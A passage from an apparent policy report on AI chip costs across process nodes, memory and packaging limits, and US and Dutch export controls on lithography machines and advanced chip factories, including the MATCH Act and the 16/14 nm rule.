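A buyer can make up for slow chips by using more of them. *AI Chips*, a 2020 report by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued that the cost would be prohibitive. Its cost model starts with a hypothetical 5 nm chip of 610 mm², the size of a P100, with 90.7 billion transistors, and estimates the cost of making and running the same number of transistors at older nodes. Wafer prices include the factory's equipment, other costs and profit, and production costs add design, packaging and testing. The totals below are for three years of use, the lifetime assumed in Khan's *Why AI Chips Matter* (2020).

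| Node | Price per wafer | Production cost per chip | Electricity per year | Three-year total | Relative to 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | $1,650 | $3,877 | $9,667 | $32,900 | 33 |
| 28 nm | $2,891 | $740 | $2,320 | $7,700 | 7.6 |
| 16/12 nm | $3,984 | $577 | $992 | $3,550 | 3.5 |
| 7 nm | $9,346 | $421 | $404 | $1,630 | 1.6 |
| 5 nm | $16,988 | $426 | $194 | $1,010 | 1 |

A chip with 90.7 billion transistors needs about eleven times as much silicon at 28 nm as at 5 nm, so it has to be divided into about eleven dies. Wafers are much cheaper at 28 nm, partly because the factory has already paid off its machines, so production costs less than twice as much as at 5 nm. But each older transistor takes more energy to switch, and the 28 nm version uses twelve times as much electricity as the 5 nm one. Over three years, electricity makes up 90 percent of the cost of the 28 nm version.

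Khan summarised state-of-the-art chips as at least ten times as cost-effective as older ones. In the table, the ratio is at least ten for 90 nm but under eight for 28 nm. Khan also counted chips at 16 nm and below as state of the art, and a 16 nm chip costs only 3.5 times as much over three years as a 5 nm one.

The factor of twelve for electricity is probably too high, because it far exceeds Dally's 2.5. Actual chips give a figure between the two. The H100 draws about a quarter as much power per transistor as the K20X while running 2.5 times as fast, so each transistor uses about a ninth as much energy per clock cycle. Some of that reduction must come from transistors sitting idle in the newer chip rather than from the manufacturing process.

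Electricity costs have fallen sharply relative to chip purchase prices since 2020. In CSET's model, a leading-edge chip costs $426 to produce and $194 a year to run. An H100 has typically sold for about $30,000, and running one all year at the model's electricity price of about 7.6 cents per kilowatt-hour costs under $500, not counting cooling. Nvidia's profit, memory and packaging make up most of the H100's price. One good die of this size costs about $640, assuming the median 4 nm wafer price of $18,500 that Epoch AI uses and the 29 good dies per wafer from the earlier example.

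So the cost of electricity would no longer rule out a 28 nm substitute for the H100. The extra electricity would cost $700 a year for each H100 replaced if the substitute used 2.5 times as much power, and about $5,100 if it used twelve times as much. Over three years, the higher figure would add up to half the price of an H100. A developer who can buy H100s freely would still have no reason to use 28 nm chips, but one who cannot could afford the electricity. Securing enough power might be harder, because replacing 100,000 H100s would take between 175 and 840 MW for the chips alone, compared with 70 MW for the H100s.

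Two other assumptions are out of date. Developers keep chips longer than three years, and IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that earlier generations were used to train frontier models for roughly four years. Wafer prices have also stayed high. Epoch AI's median for a 5 nm wafer is $17,500, slightly above CSET's estimate from when the process was new.

Sources disagree on whether transistors are still getting cheaper. In PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago*, Google's Milind Shah says 100 million gates cost about as much today as they did at 28 nm. PC Gamer was sceptical, because a mid-sized Nvidia graphics chip had 3.5 billion transistors in 2012 and its modern counterpart has 35 billion. *Defying Moore*, in *Communications of the ACM*, estimates that the cost per transistor halved between 12 and 3 nm, with almost all of the fall coming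 before 5 nm.

### Memory bandwidth

Trained language models show most clearly how memory can limit a chip. To generate each word or part of a word, the chip has to read all the model's weights. A model with 30 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 60 gigabytes, which an H100 needs 18 milliseconds to read at 3.35 TB/s. The arithmetic, one multiplication and one addition per weight, takes only 0.06 milliseconds. With a single user, the arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99 percent of the time. The operator can serve about 300 users at once, reading each weight once and applying it to all of them, but each conversation also takes up memory.

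This mismatch has grown. The K20X could do 16 operations in the time it took to read one byte from memory, and the H100 can do about 300. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, memory bandwidth across Nvidia's range doubled about every 3.3 years, less than half the pace of 16-bit arithmetic. Rubin partly reverses the trend, at about 180 operations per byte.

Finer transistors do little to increase memory bandwidth, which depends on how many wires connect the processor to its memory and how fast each wire can carry data. Since 2016 Nvidia has used high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies connected vertically through the silicon. Rubin reads from memory 6.6 times as fast as the H100 because it has eight stacks instead of five, has 2,048 data wires per stack instead of 1,024, and sends about twice as many bits per second over each wire.

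Moving data farther also takes more energy. According to Dally's slides, reading 32 bits takes 640 picojoules from ordinary external memory and 5 picojoules from a small memory next to the arithmetic unit. A 16-bit multiplication takes 1.1 picojoules.

*Defying Moore* uses the memory limit to argue that old nodes are better than they look. It sorts a network's work into three kinds. Some is limited by arithmetic, some by memory bandwidth and some by delays, such as waiting for one small step to finish before the next can start. The total gain from a newer node is then:

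speedup = 1 / (memory share / memory speedup + arithmetic share / arithmetic speedup + delay share / delay speedup)

The article divides a language model's time into 64 percent arithmetic, 10 percent delays and 26 percent memory. Moving from 12 to 3 nm gives 6.7 times as many arithmetic units, each 2.2 times as fast, for an arithmetic speedup of 14.5. Delays shrink by a factor of 2.6, the square root of 6.7. Memory does not improve, because a 12 nm chip can use the same HBM as a 3 nm one. The overall speedup is therefore 1 / (0.26 + 0.04 + 0.04), or 2.9. In a check on the V100 and A100, the article's formula predicted a speedup of 2.3 for the language model BERT, against a measured 2.1.

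The result depends heavily on the share of memory-bound work. If arithmetic took 90 percent of the time and memory 10 percent, the same formula would give a speedup of 6.2. Large training runs tend to be closer to this case, because they apply each weight to thousands of inputs at once. The article also proposes a 12 nm design called Galileo and concludes that it could outperform the A100 and the H100, but this conclusion rests on modelling, and nobody has manufactured the chip.

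Both the formula and Galileo assume that the maker of the 12 nm chip can buy the latest HBM. According to Epoch AI, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in quantity. A country cut off from those suppliers would lose much of the advantage that *Defying Moore* finds in older nodes.

### The largest die a machine can print

A standard lithography machine exposes an area of at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², at a time. The size of the mask and the optics set this limit. The V100, A100 and H100 dies are all close to it, so after 2017 Nvidia could not make its dies much bigger.

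It put two dies in one package instead. In the B200, they are joined by a 10 TB/s connection, faster than the chip's memory, and software treats them as one processor. Nvidia had sold boards with two dies before, such as the K80, but those dies communicated through a comparatively slow switch, as Del Sozzo and colleagues point out. Other companies go further. AMD's MI300X stacks eight small computing dies on four larger ones, and its package contains over 40 cm² of silicon, twice as much as Blackwell's, according to TechInsights' *The Hidden Environmental Cost of Advanced AI Chips*. The American company Cerebras prints wires across the gaps between exposures and sells most of a wafer as a single chip.

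High-NA EUV halves the maximum area of a single exposure, to about 429 mm², because its optics shrink the mask's pattern eightfold in one direction and fourfold in the other, while older machines shrink it fourfold in both. Making a die the size of an H100's with the finest features would require joining two exposures precisely.

The parts that connect the chips in a package do not need fine features. The processor and its HBM usually sit on an interposer, a slab that carries the wiring between them. In TSMC's original silicon version, the finest wires are around 0.4 µm wide, which a stepper of the Pentium Pro's generation could print. The hard part is joining large pieces of silicon through tens of thousands of solder connections without cracking, warping or misaligning any of them. One bad joint can waste several expensive dies. Packaging capacity has at times limited the supply of AI chips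 more than the supply of wafers has.

### Links between chips

A large model does not fit on one chip. Dally estimated that it took 20 H100s just to hold the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Each chip computes part of a layer, then exchanges results with the others before the next layer can begin.

An H100 can exchange data with the other chips in its server at 900 GB/s, about a quarter of the rate at which it reads its own memory. Its network connection to other servers carries 50 GB/s (400 gigabits per second). Developers therefore divide a model so that the chips that exchange the most data are in the same server. Nvidia has also enlarged the group of chips that shares the fast links. Its GB200 rack connects 72 chips, with a combined bandwidth of 130 TB/s.

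If eight slower chips replaced each H100, results that used to stay on one die would have to travel between packages. A group of 72 chips joined by fast links would have the arithmetic capacity of only nine H100s. The network can be improved without finer transistors, but cables, switches and optical connections cost money and use power.

### The leading edge in late 2026

At the end of 2025, TSMC began volume production of its 2 nm process, which uses the same type of transistor as Intel's 18A. AMD announced in January 2026 that it would use 2 nm for the computing dies of its MI455X, while Nvidia stayed with 3 nm for Rubin. TSMC was planning to charge up to $30,000 for a 2 nm wafer, and a rumoured $45,000 for the "1.6 nm" generation after it, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers*. Epoch AI's median for a 3 nm wafer is $20,000. TSMC advertises about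 15 percent more density at 2 nm, so at these prices a transistor becomes about 30 percent more expensive, and chip designers are paying for lower power consumption more than for cheaper transistors.

No chip in the table was made with High-NA EUV. One High-NA machine costs more than $400 million, according to the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE). Intel was still planning trial production for 2027, and TSMC has said it can make even its "1.4 nm" generation without High-NA. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) predicts that further improvement in chips will come from design, materials and ways of combining dies.

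The supply of standard EUV machines still limits how many leading-edge chips the industry can add. 3DTested's *TSMC's Estimated Wafer Prices Revealed* reports ASML's rule of thumb that a factory needs one machine per EUV layer for every 45,000 wafers a month. TSMC's N3E process has 19 EUV layers, so a factory making 45,000 wafers a month on it needs 19 machines. ASML makes about 70 machines a year and would barely pass 100 a year by 2030, according to an analyst's forecast on the investor site LongPort.

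If each wafer gave 29 good dies, the factory with those 19 machines would produce about 15.7 million dies a year, enough for 7.8 million Rubins. Their combined 16-bit speed would equal that of more than 30 million H100s. They would need 63 million stacks of HBM and about 16 GW of electricity, not counting cooling or the rest of the computer. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI data centres had a total capacity of tens of gigawatts in late 2025.

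In practice phones, personal computers and memory factories compete for the same machines. AI chips also compete with one another, and IFP points out that Nvidia's older Hopper and newer Blackwell chips draw on much of the same memory, wafer and packaging capacity. HBM takes up about four times the wafer area of ordinary memory for the same amount of data, according to LongPort, so making more of it leaves less memory for everything else. Fortune (2026) reported in May that manufacturers were diverting production lines to AI chips and that the resulting shortages were raising the prices of other electronics and cars. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, described the company's advanced capacity as "about three times short" of AI demand, according to the blog Live in the Future.

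Power would remain a limit even with more wafers. In May 2026, Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, said that energy efficiency had overtaken computing power as the main constraint on chip development (*Energy Use Forcing Rethink of AI Chip Design, TSMC Says*, a Reuters report reposted by Nenni, 2026). He said customers wanted faster chips, but only if they did not use more electricity.

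## Export limits on lithography machines, from Wassenaar to the MATCH Act

The Dutch company ASML makes every EUV machine sold in the world and about 90 percent of the immersion machines, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a study for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. A government that can influence ASML's sales can therefore influence who makes the chips with the smallest features. Since the 1990s, officials have decided which machines require an export licence mainly by the wavelength of the light and the smallest feature the machine can print.

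### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an export-control agreement among 42 countries, named after the Dutch town where diplomats negotiated it. It began work in 1996 as the successor to COCOM, the committee through which Western countries had kept military technology from the Soviet bloc. Members agree by consensus on lists of weapons and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each member then writes the lists into its own law and decides which exports to allow, and no member can veto another's sale. Russia is a member, but China is not.

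The dual-use list has two tests for lithography machines, and a machine that meets either one is controlled. Members have relaxed both tests several times. The main steps, with approximate dates, were:

| Period | Controlled if the light is shorter than | Or if the smallest feature is at most | Light source just outside the wavelength limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s | 400 nm | 0.7 µm | 436 nm mercury lamp |
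| Early 2000s | 350 nm | 0.35 µm | 365 nm mercury lamp |
| Late 2000s | 245 nm | 180 nm | 248 nm laser |
| Since the mid-2010s | 193 nm | 45 nm | 193 nm laser |

Each wavelength limit is just below the wavelength of a standard light source, so each revision removed one more type of machine from the wavelength test. In the late 1990s the list still covered the 365 nm steppers that had printed most of the first 0.35 µm chips. A few years later it no longer did, even though the feature limit was now 0.35 µm, because the list calculated the smallest feature with a fixed factor of 0.7 in place of k1. For a stepper with a numerical aperture of 0.60, that gives 0.7 × 365 / 0.60, or 426 nm, so a machine that factories used for 0.35 µm chips legally counted as a 0.43 µm machine.

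The limits changed because chipmaking technology advanced. By the early 2000s leading factories had switched to 248 and 193 nm light, and chipmakers such as Micron were selling their older steppers second-hand. Requiring a licence for a machine that many sellers offer burdens exporters and stops few buyers. Members made similar arguments about chips and computers. *House Document 107-235*, a report to Congress, describes talks in 2001 in which most members wanted to stop controlling general-purpose microprocessors and drastically loosen the limits on computers. They cited rapid technological advances and doubts about whether such goods could be controlled, but the talks did not reach consensus.

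The Wassenaar list did little to hold back China's chip industry. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that Chinese manufacturing technology was seven to ten years behind American technology in 1986 and two years or less behind by 2002. If transistor density doubles every two years, a lag of seven to ten years means chips with 1/11 to 1/32 the density of American ones, while a lag of two years means chips with half the density. China had bought much of the technology abroad. According to GAO, the Wassenaar limits did not prevent this because the United States was the only member concerned about China's purchases. A tighter feature-size limit would not have helped, since the other members would still have approved the sales.

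The United States also faced the problem of verifying how Chinese factories used controlled equipment, which returned twenty years later. It allowed some factories to receive this equipment without a licence for each shipment if officials had approved the factory beforehand. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) warned that weaknesses in this programme might leave the Commerce Department unable to ensure that the factories used the equipment as intended. A lithography machine prints whatever pattern is on the mask, so the effectiveness of a rule based on what the buyer plans to make depends on inspections.

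### The 45 nm limit

The list defines a machine's "minimum resolvable feature size" by formula:

minimum resolvable feature = wavelength × K / NA

This is the Rayleigh criterion with a fixed legal constant, K, in place of the k1 that engineers use. Engineers know what feature size they have to print and use the formula to calculate k1, a measure of how difficult the printing will be. Graphien, a chip-industry veteran writing under a pseudonym, points out in the 2023 article *Litho World & Commerce* that regulators instead choose K and calculate a feature size, which may not match what the machine prints in practice.

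Until 2023 K was 0.35. With the 45 nm limit, that value exempted every immersion machine:

| Machine | Wavelength (nm) | NA | Legal feature size at K = 0.35 (nm) | Legal feature size at K = 0.25 (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry 248 nm | 248 | 0.93 | 93 | 67 |
| Dry 193 nm | 193 | 0.93 | 73 | 52 |
| Early immersion | 193 | 1.20 | 56 | 40 |
| Current immersion | 193 | 1.35 | 50 | 36 |

The best immersion machines can print features of about 38 nm, according to Graphien, but the law treated them as 50 nm machines. No 193 nm machine that uses water could have met the 45 nm test at K = 0.35, because it would have needed a numerical aperture of 0.35 × 193 / 45, or 1.50, and the refractive index of water caps the aperture at about 1.44. The wavelength test already controlled machines with shorter wavelengths, such as EUV machines. The feature-size limit did not restrict the machines China was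 buying.

Graphien blames this on a misunderstanding at the US Commerce Department, which kept the 45 nm limit and K = 0.35 in its rules when it announced broad new restrictions on China's chip industry in October 2022. But the department had taken both numbers from the Wassenaar list. The Wassenaar members may well have meant to exempt immersion machines, since they also set the wavelength limit at "shorter than 193 nm", which leaves out 193 nm light itself. By 2022 the United States wanted to control those machines, but the definition it had kept did not cover them.

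The Dutch government changed K to 0.25 in new rules of June 2023, and the Commerce Department did the same in October. At K = 0.25, a 193 nm machine meets the 45 nm test if its numerical aperture is at least 1.07. No dry machine can reach that, because a numerical aperture in air cannot exceed 1. Practically all immersion machines, which have water under the lens, exceed 1.07, so the test now separates them from dry machines.

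The new K is the lowest k1 that is physically possible, so the law's formula gives an immersion machine a feature size of 36 nm, which no factory prints in a single exposure. This does no harm, since a K of 0.27, about the lowest k1 that immersion machines reach in practice, would have put every machine in the table on the same side of the law's limit. Graphien suggests that a lithographer would have left out the formula and set a maximum aperture. An aperture limit would be easier to check and would have made the earlier gap obvious.

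### Overlay

Export limits on all immersion machines would have covered the old ones that factories use for car and appliance chips. The Dutch and US governments therefore added a second condition, a limit on overlay, which is the error in aligning one printed layer with another.

Overlay matters most in multi-patterning. Suppose a factory prints lines 20 nm wide, spaced 80 nm centre to centre, then prints a second set halfway between them. The finished pattern has a line every 40 nm, with gaps of 20 nm. If the second exposure lands 2.5 nm to one side, the gaps alternate between 17.5 and 22.5 nm. With a 5 nm error, the gaps are 15 and 25 nm, and some neighbouring wires may touch or leak current. With three or four exposures per layer, each set of lines has to align with all the others.

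The rules are based on the overlay measured when the same machine prints both patterns. Engineers call this single-machine overlay. The legal term is "dedicated chuck overlay" (the chuck is the part that holds the wafer). The Dutch rule of June 2023 covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nm or less. ASML's NXT:2000i needed a licence because its overlay is about 1.4 nm. The older NXT:1980Di did not, although its overlay, about 1.6 nm, is larger by only about the width of an atom.

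The rules measure overlay error on a single machine, but factories normally send each wafer to whichever machine in a matched group is free. This keeps production moving but nearly doubles the error. Graphien describes three ways to reduce it: a factory can print all the exposures of a critical layer on one machine, measure the alignment at more points on each wafer, or strip the resist from badly aligned wafers and print them again with corrections. All three take up machine time. If 30 percent of wafers need reprinting, the factory needs 30 percent more machines.

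A company cut off from EUV may accept those drawbacks. Relying on one machine for a critical layer is risky because it could break down, but according to Graphien, ASML's immersion machines work more than 97 percent of the time and can run for months without attention. If one fails badly, ASML sends a team of engineers within hours under its service contract. A Chinese factory could therefore get the precision it needed for 7 nm chips from the 1980Di, which the 1.5 nm limit was meant to allow.

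In October 2023 the United States added a second overlay band, from 1.5 to 2.4 nm, which covers the 1980Di. At 2.4 nm, a machine working alone aligns about as badly as a matched group did at the 7 nm node, where multi-patterning became impractical for volume production. Graphien judged that the new limit would probably block new 7 and 10 nm production lines but not 14 nm ones, since 14 nm chips need only two exposures per layer and the same techniques would work for them. Other process steps can also position the second set of lines without a second aligned exposure, which makes overlay less important.

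Overlay also depends partly on software. Graphien expected that ASML might keep selling the 1980Di with its overlay deliberately worsened, and noted that the company could later restore it. Limits on a machine's performance as shipped are therefore only as effective as the controls on its software. Fedasiuk and Torres write that the Commerce Department restricted software that could unlock DUV machines for multi-patterning in December 2024, but that Chinese engineers have reportedly kept developing their own tools for making 7 nm chips on older ASML equipment.

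### The Dutch and US rules in force

The resolution and overlay tests apply together, so an immersion machine is controlled only if it meets both. Just after the US rule came out, Graphien wrote that the resolution test might apply on its own, which would have banned every immersion machine, but the governments have not applied it that way.

| Machine | Netherlands | United States |
|---|---|---|
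| EUV | No exports to China since 2019 | Controlled because of its wavelength |
| Newer immersion, overlay up to 1.5 nm (NXT:2000i and later) | Licence required since September 2023 | Licence required since November 2023 |
| Older immersion, overlay of 1.5 to 2.4 nm (NXT:1970i and 1980i) | Licence required since September 2024 | Since November 2023, covers foreign-made machines if they go to factories making advanced chips |
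| Oldest immersion and all dry machines | No limit based on the machine | No limit based on the machine |

The Dutch government stopped EUV exports in 2019 (first row) under American pressure because, as Graphien recounts, US officials believed that only EUV could make 7 nm chips in volume. That belief soon proved wrong, as both TSMC and SMIC made their first 7 nm chips with immersion machines.

The United States can restrict exports of a machine built in the Netherlands because it contains American parts. US export controls normally exempt foreign products with only a small amount of American content, but the 2023 rule removed that exemption for older immersion machines sold to advanced chip factories. After the Dutch government added the same machines to its own export control list in September 2024, ASML applied to The Hague instead of Washington for licences to export them.

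The United States and its allies adopted these controls outside Wassenaar, where one member can block a change. Russia is a member, and after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, they could hardly expect it to consent to tighter limits. American, Dutch and Japanese officials instead reached an informal agreement in January 2023, whose details they have not published, and each country then changed its own rules. Fedasiuk and Torres count about two years between the first US restrictions and the Dutch rule on older immersion machines, and Chinese chipmakers used the time to stock up.

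### Rules that depend on the buyer

Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese buyers took 70 percent of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024, or about 90 out of 129, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. The sales were legal because most American restrictions apply to named companies or to factories making advanced chips. A Chinese firm that was not on a list and said it would make older chips could buy a machine capable of making 7 nm chips.

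*The Lithography Loophole* estimates the output of those 90 machines. At 275 wafers an hour, a machine running all year without stopping makes 2.4 million passes over a wafer. A 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and about a dozen of its layers need two to four exposures each. Fedasiuk and Torres conclude that the 90 machines could support several million 7 nm wafers, which is on the high side. The machines can make at most about 217 million passes a year, enough for around two million wafers if they print every layer. They could reach several million only if dry machines printed most of the less demanding layers.

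Huawei, SMIC's main customer for AI chips, needs far less. Its target for 2026, according to the study, is 1.6 million logic dies. Suppose a wafer holds 65 large dies, as in the earlier example, and only 20 percent of them work, which is the yield the study cites for SMIC's 5 nm process. Huawei would then need about 123,000 wafers and some 14 million passes. Six machines running continuously could do that, or twelve at half speed. Even if Huawei needs several times as many machines, China had bought enough immersion machines by 2024 to meet the target. China's output of AI chips must therefore depend heavily on other things, such as yield, memory and packaging, and a ban on further sales would mainly limit later growth.

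The study, published in April 2026, recommends three changes:

1. Congress should have the Commerce Department control machines by what they can do, using measurable properties such as wavelength, aperture, overlay and immersion, whatever the buyer says it will make.
2. Officials should presume that an application to export an advanced lithography machine to China will be refused, whichever company is buying.
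3. The United States should work with allies to stop ASML and other firms from servicing immersion machines already in China that can make near-frontier chips.

The first proposal is a smaller change than it sounds, because the Dutch and US limits already use wavelength, aperture and overlay. But their thresholds are not low enough to cover all the immersion machines that are useful for multi-patterning. The second proposal would do more to close this gap, because the export decision would no longer depend on who the buyer is.

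In one of Fedasiuk and Torres's examples, SMIC was testing whether an immersion machine designed for 28 nm chips could make 7 nm ones. No export rule could have kept that machine from SMIC, because it was made in China.

They do address another way around the controls, buying components through third countries and assembling a machine in China. They answer that this is much slower than buying a complete machine, and that regulators can extend the limits to vital components later. They propose that the United States use its foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to goods made abroad with American technology, if allies refuse to cooperate. The rule covers ASML's machines partly because their light sources come from Cymer in California. They call using the rule a last resort, and accept that it would cause friction with the Netherlands and probably lead China to retaliate.

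### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. It calls on allies to match American restrictions by banning the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment in countries such as China, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). Fedasiuk and Torres describe the original bill as a ban on "choke point" tools, including immersion machines, with a timetable for diplomacy. If allies had not acted by the end of that timetable, the United States would have to impose the stricter controls alone.

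Unlike the rules in force, the original bill covers a whole country instead of selected factories and applies to machines that ASML has already delivered. Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, also want tighter controls but emphasize winning the support of America's partners. The experience of Wassenaar supports that emphasis, since the American limits of the 1990s failed when other sellers did not share the aim.

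In July lawmakers moved to add the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill, which often carries other legislation because Congress passes it every year. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July. It was unclear until the last moment whether the MATCH Act would stay in the bill after negotiations with the Senate. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the act too broad and said it might have to wait until 2027, as IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December.

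The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text, which included the act, the same day. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, said the negotiators had softened the original, but that the act would still require a ban on the use of American technology in exports of several critical advanced tools that China can now buy (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The negotiated bill also presses allies to stop servicing tools in Chinese factories, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised in Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). This is weaker than an outright ban, and how much weaker will depend on whether the United States acts alone if allies refuse.

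On 9 December the bill was not yet law. The House could vote on it that week, and the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was on his way to Washington to argue against the MATCH Act.

### The objections from ASML and the Netherlands

China provided more than a third of ASML's revenue in 2024 and about a fifth in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives a figure of up to $9 billion for the sales at risk. ABC News reports that the research firm Morningstar estimated 5 to 7 billion euros, compared with total sales of 32.7 billion in 2025. Because Morningstar also thought strong demand would let ASML sell most of those machines elsewhere, lost revenue is not the company's best argument against the act.

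ASML's main argument against the MATCH Act is that a ban would backfire. The company has repeatedly called the act a terrible idea and says it would speed up the development of China's own chipmaking equipment, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Taiwanese newspaper Digitimes. A Chinese factory that can buy from ASML has little reason to struggle with an untested domestic machine. If it cannot, it buys from local toolmakers instead, and its engineers help them find and fix faults in their machines.

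Supporters of the act can reply that China is already trying to replace ASML's machines. SMIC was testing a Chinese immersion machine while Chinese companies could still buy ASML's, and China has good reason to expect further restrictions whether or not this bill passes. But a countrywide ban would also push many factories that make ordinary chips, and have so far had no need for another supplier, to look for one. The ban's value depends above all on how long China would take to build comparable machines in large numbers. The ban would hold back China's output for most of that time if it takes ten years, but would achieve little if it takes three, and ASML would permanently lose a market.

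The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States deciding European export policy. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the act "extremely ill-advised and, furthermore, unnecessary", given existing rules, and said Europe must be able to determine its own economic future, ABC News reports. The Dutch parliament has backed the government, and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export limits through consultation. This opposition could affect whether a ban lasts, since Dutch officials would have to enforce much of it, but it isn't evidence about whether a ban would work technically.

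### Ending service for machines already in China

A sales ban leaves several hundred DUV machines working in China. Fedasiuk and Torres say these machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, often from ASML's own on-site staff, and argue that they could run indefinitely with continued service. Since a small share of them could print all of Huawei's planned AI dies, a law meant to reduce China's current output would have to cover machines already installed.

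Cutting off service would probably do the most harm to the most advanced chip production. A machine that drifts out of adjustment can still print, but its overlay gets worse. This matters much less for a 28 nm chip, which needs few double exposures, than for a 7 nm chip, which needs up to four exposures per layer. Running critical layers on a single machine also depends on quick repairs. Without ASML's engineers, a breakdown that used to take hours to fix could stop a production line for weeks.

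The effect would not be immediate, however. Machines that run for months unattended would keep running for a while. Their owners have had ample warning to stockpile spare parts, and could also strip some machines to repair others. If a dozen or even fifty machines are enough to make Huawei's dies, a country with several hundred can lose many before that production stops. Factories making ordinary chips would probably give up their machines and parts first.

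The same immersion machine can print 28 nm chips for cars and layers of 7 nm AI chips, so a rule based on the machine's capability treats factories making either kind alike. Fedasiuk and Torres favor this approach because exempting ordinary factories would give advanced ones somewhere to have their machines maintained. But a measure aimed at AI chips would then also reduce the supply of cheap chips that Chinese factories sell to the rest of the world.

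Service visits can also give regulators information. An engineer who adjusts a machine can see which factory it is in and may learn how heavily the factory uses it and how precisely it has to align. Governments could make reporting these details a condition of continued service, but they would lose that opportunity if the visits stopped. Chinese owners might respond to a reporting requirement by turning ASML's engineers away, but they would then have to do without the maintenance.

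## The US limit on chips made at 16/14 nanometres or finer

Since October 2022, what a chip factory in China can buy from American suppliers has depended on the chips it makes. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, set a limit for each of three kinds of chip. A seller needs a licence for anything covered by American export law, from machines to chemicals, if it knows the product will go to a factory in China that makes chips beyond any of these limits.

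| Kind of chip | Limit in October 2022 | Limit since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic (processors) | Non-planar transistors, or a node of 16/14 nm or less | The same |
| Flash memory (NAND) | 128 layers or more | The same |
| Working memory (DRAM) | Half-pitch of 18 nm or less | Cell area under 0.0026 µm², or over 0.20 gigabits per mm², or over 3,000 vertical connections per die |

By default, officials refuse a licence for a Chinese-owned factory, but they decide case by case if the owner is American or from an allied country. American citizens also need a licence to help such a factory with products that American law does not otherwise cover.

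The limits apply to a factory's whole output. If it makes some 14 nm chips, supplies for its 65 nm production need a licence too. A factory that makes only older chips can still buy most things freely, so sellers have to find out what each customer makes. Some sellers asked the government for a list of the advanced factories, because two suppliers could reach different conclusions about the same factory. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) that it would name more companies over time but that no list would be complete.

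### Why 16/14 nm

The bureau said it restricted finer chips because they run faster, store more data and compute more efficiently. It did not explain why it set the limit at 16/14 nm rather than 20 or 10 nm. The most likely reason is the change in transistor shape. According to *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers*, the industry moved to fin-shaped transistors below the 20 nm node.

In a planar (flat) transistor, the gate controls the channel only from above. When the gate is very short, current can leak through silicon too far below for the gate to shut it off. In a fin, no part of the channel is far from the gate. This lowers n in the leakage formula given earlier from about 1.4 to perhaps 1.15, so a transistor with a threshold of 0.29 V leaks no more than a planar one with a threshold of 0.35 V, and the chip can run at a lower voltage. In CSET's cost model, moving from 28 to 16 nm cuts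 a chip's electricity use by 57 percent but its production cost by only 22 percent.

The new shape is also easy to verify, since a laboratory can cut a chip open and see the fins under an electron microscope. The node name is much harder to check because it is not a measured length. The American rules now define "16/14 nm" by reference to a figure in *More Moore* (2016), a white paper from the IEEE's industry roadmap, the IRDS. *More Moore* says that there is "not yet a consensus on the node naming" among manufacturers. It describes processes by gate pitch and metal pitch instead, so P70M56 means 70 nm between gates and 56 nm between wires.

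A formula from ASML, which SemiWiki's *The 2016 Leading Edge Semiconductor Landscape* uses to compare manufacturers, turns those two pitches into a single number:

standard node = 0.14 × (half the gate pitch × half the metal pitch)^0.67

TSMC's 16 nm process has a gate pitch of 90 nm and a metal pitch of 64 nm. Using half of each pitch, the formula gives 0.14 × (45 × 32)^0.67, or 18.3 nm. Intel lists a gate pitch of 70 nm for its 14 nm process, and with a metal pitch of 52 nm the formula gives 13.4 nm. A limit of 16 nm on this scale would have covered Intel's process but not TSMC's. A limit based on pitch could not separate TSMC's 16 nm process from its earlier 20 nm one, because the two have the same pitches and differ mainly in the shape of the transistor.

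The logic limit therefore depends mainly on the term "non-planar". That term also covers Intel's "22 nm" process of 2011, which had fins, even though the number in its name is above the limit. The node number matters only for flat transistors with very fine dimensions, which some manufacturers build on a layer of insulator. A law could avoid node names altogether. Gargini, the IEEE roadmap's chairman, has proposed describing a process by its gate pitch, its metal pitch and its number of transistor layers, according to Samuel Moore.

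### The memory limits

The limit on flash memory is set in layers because manufacturers had largely stopped shrinking its features. They increase capacity by stacking more layers of memory cells, and finer lithography contributes little to this growth. According to the IRDS white paper, chips with 64 layers were just entering volume production in 2016, and 128 layers were expected to be achievable.

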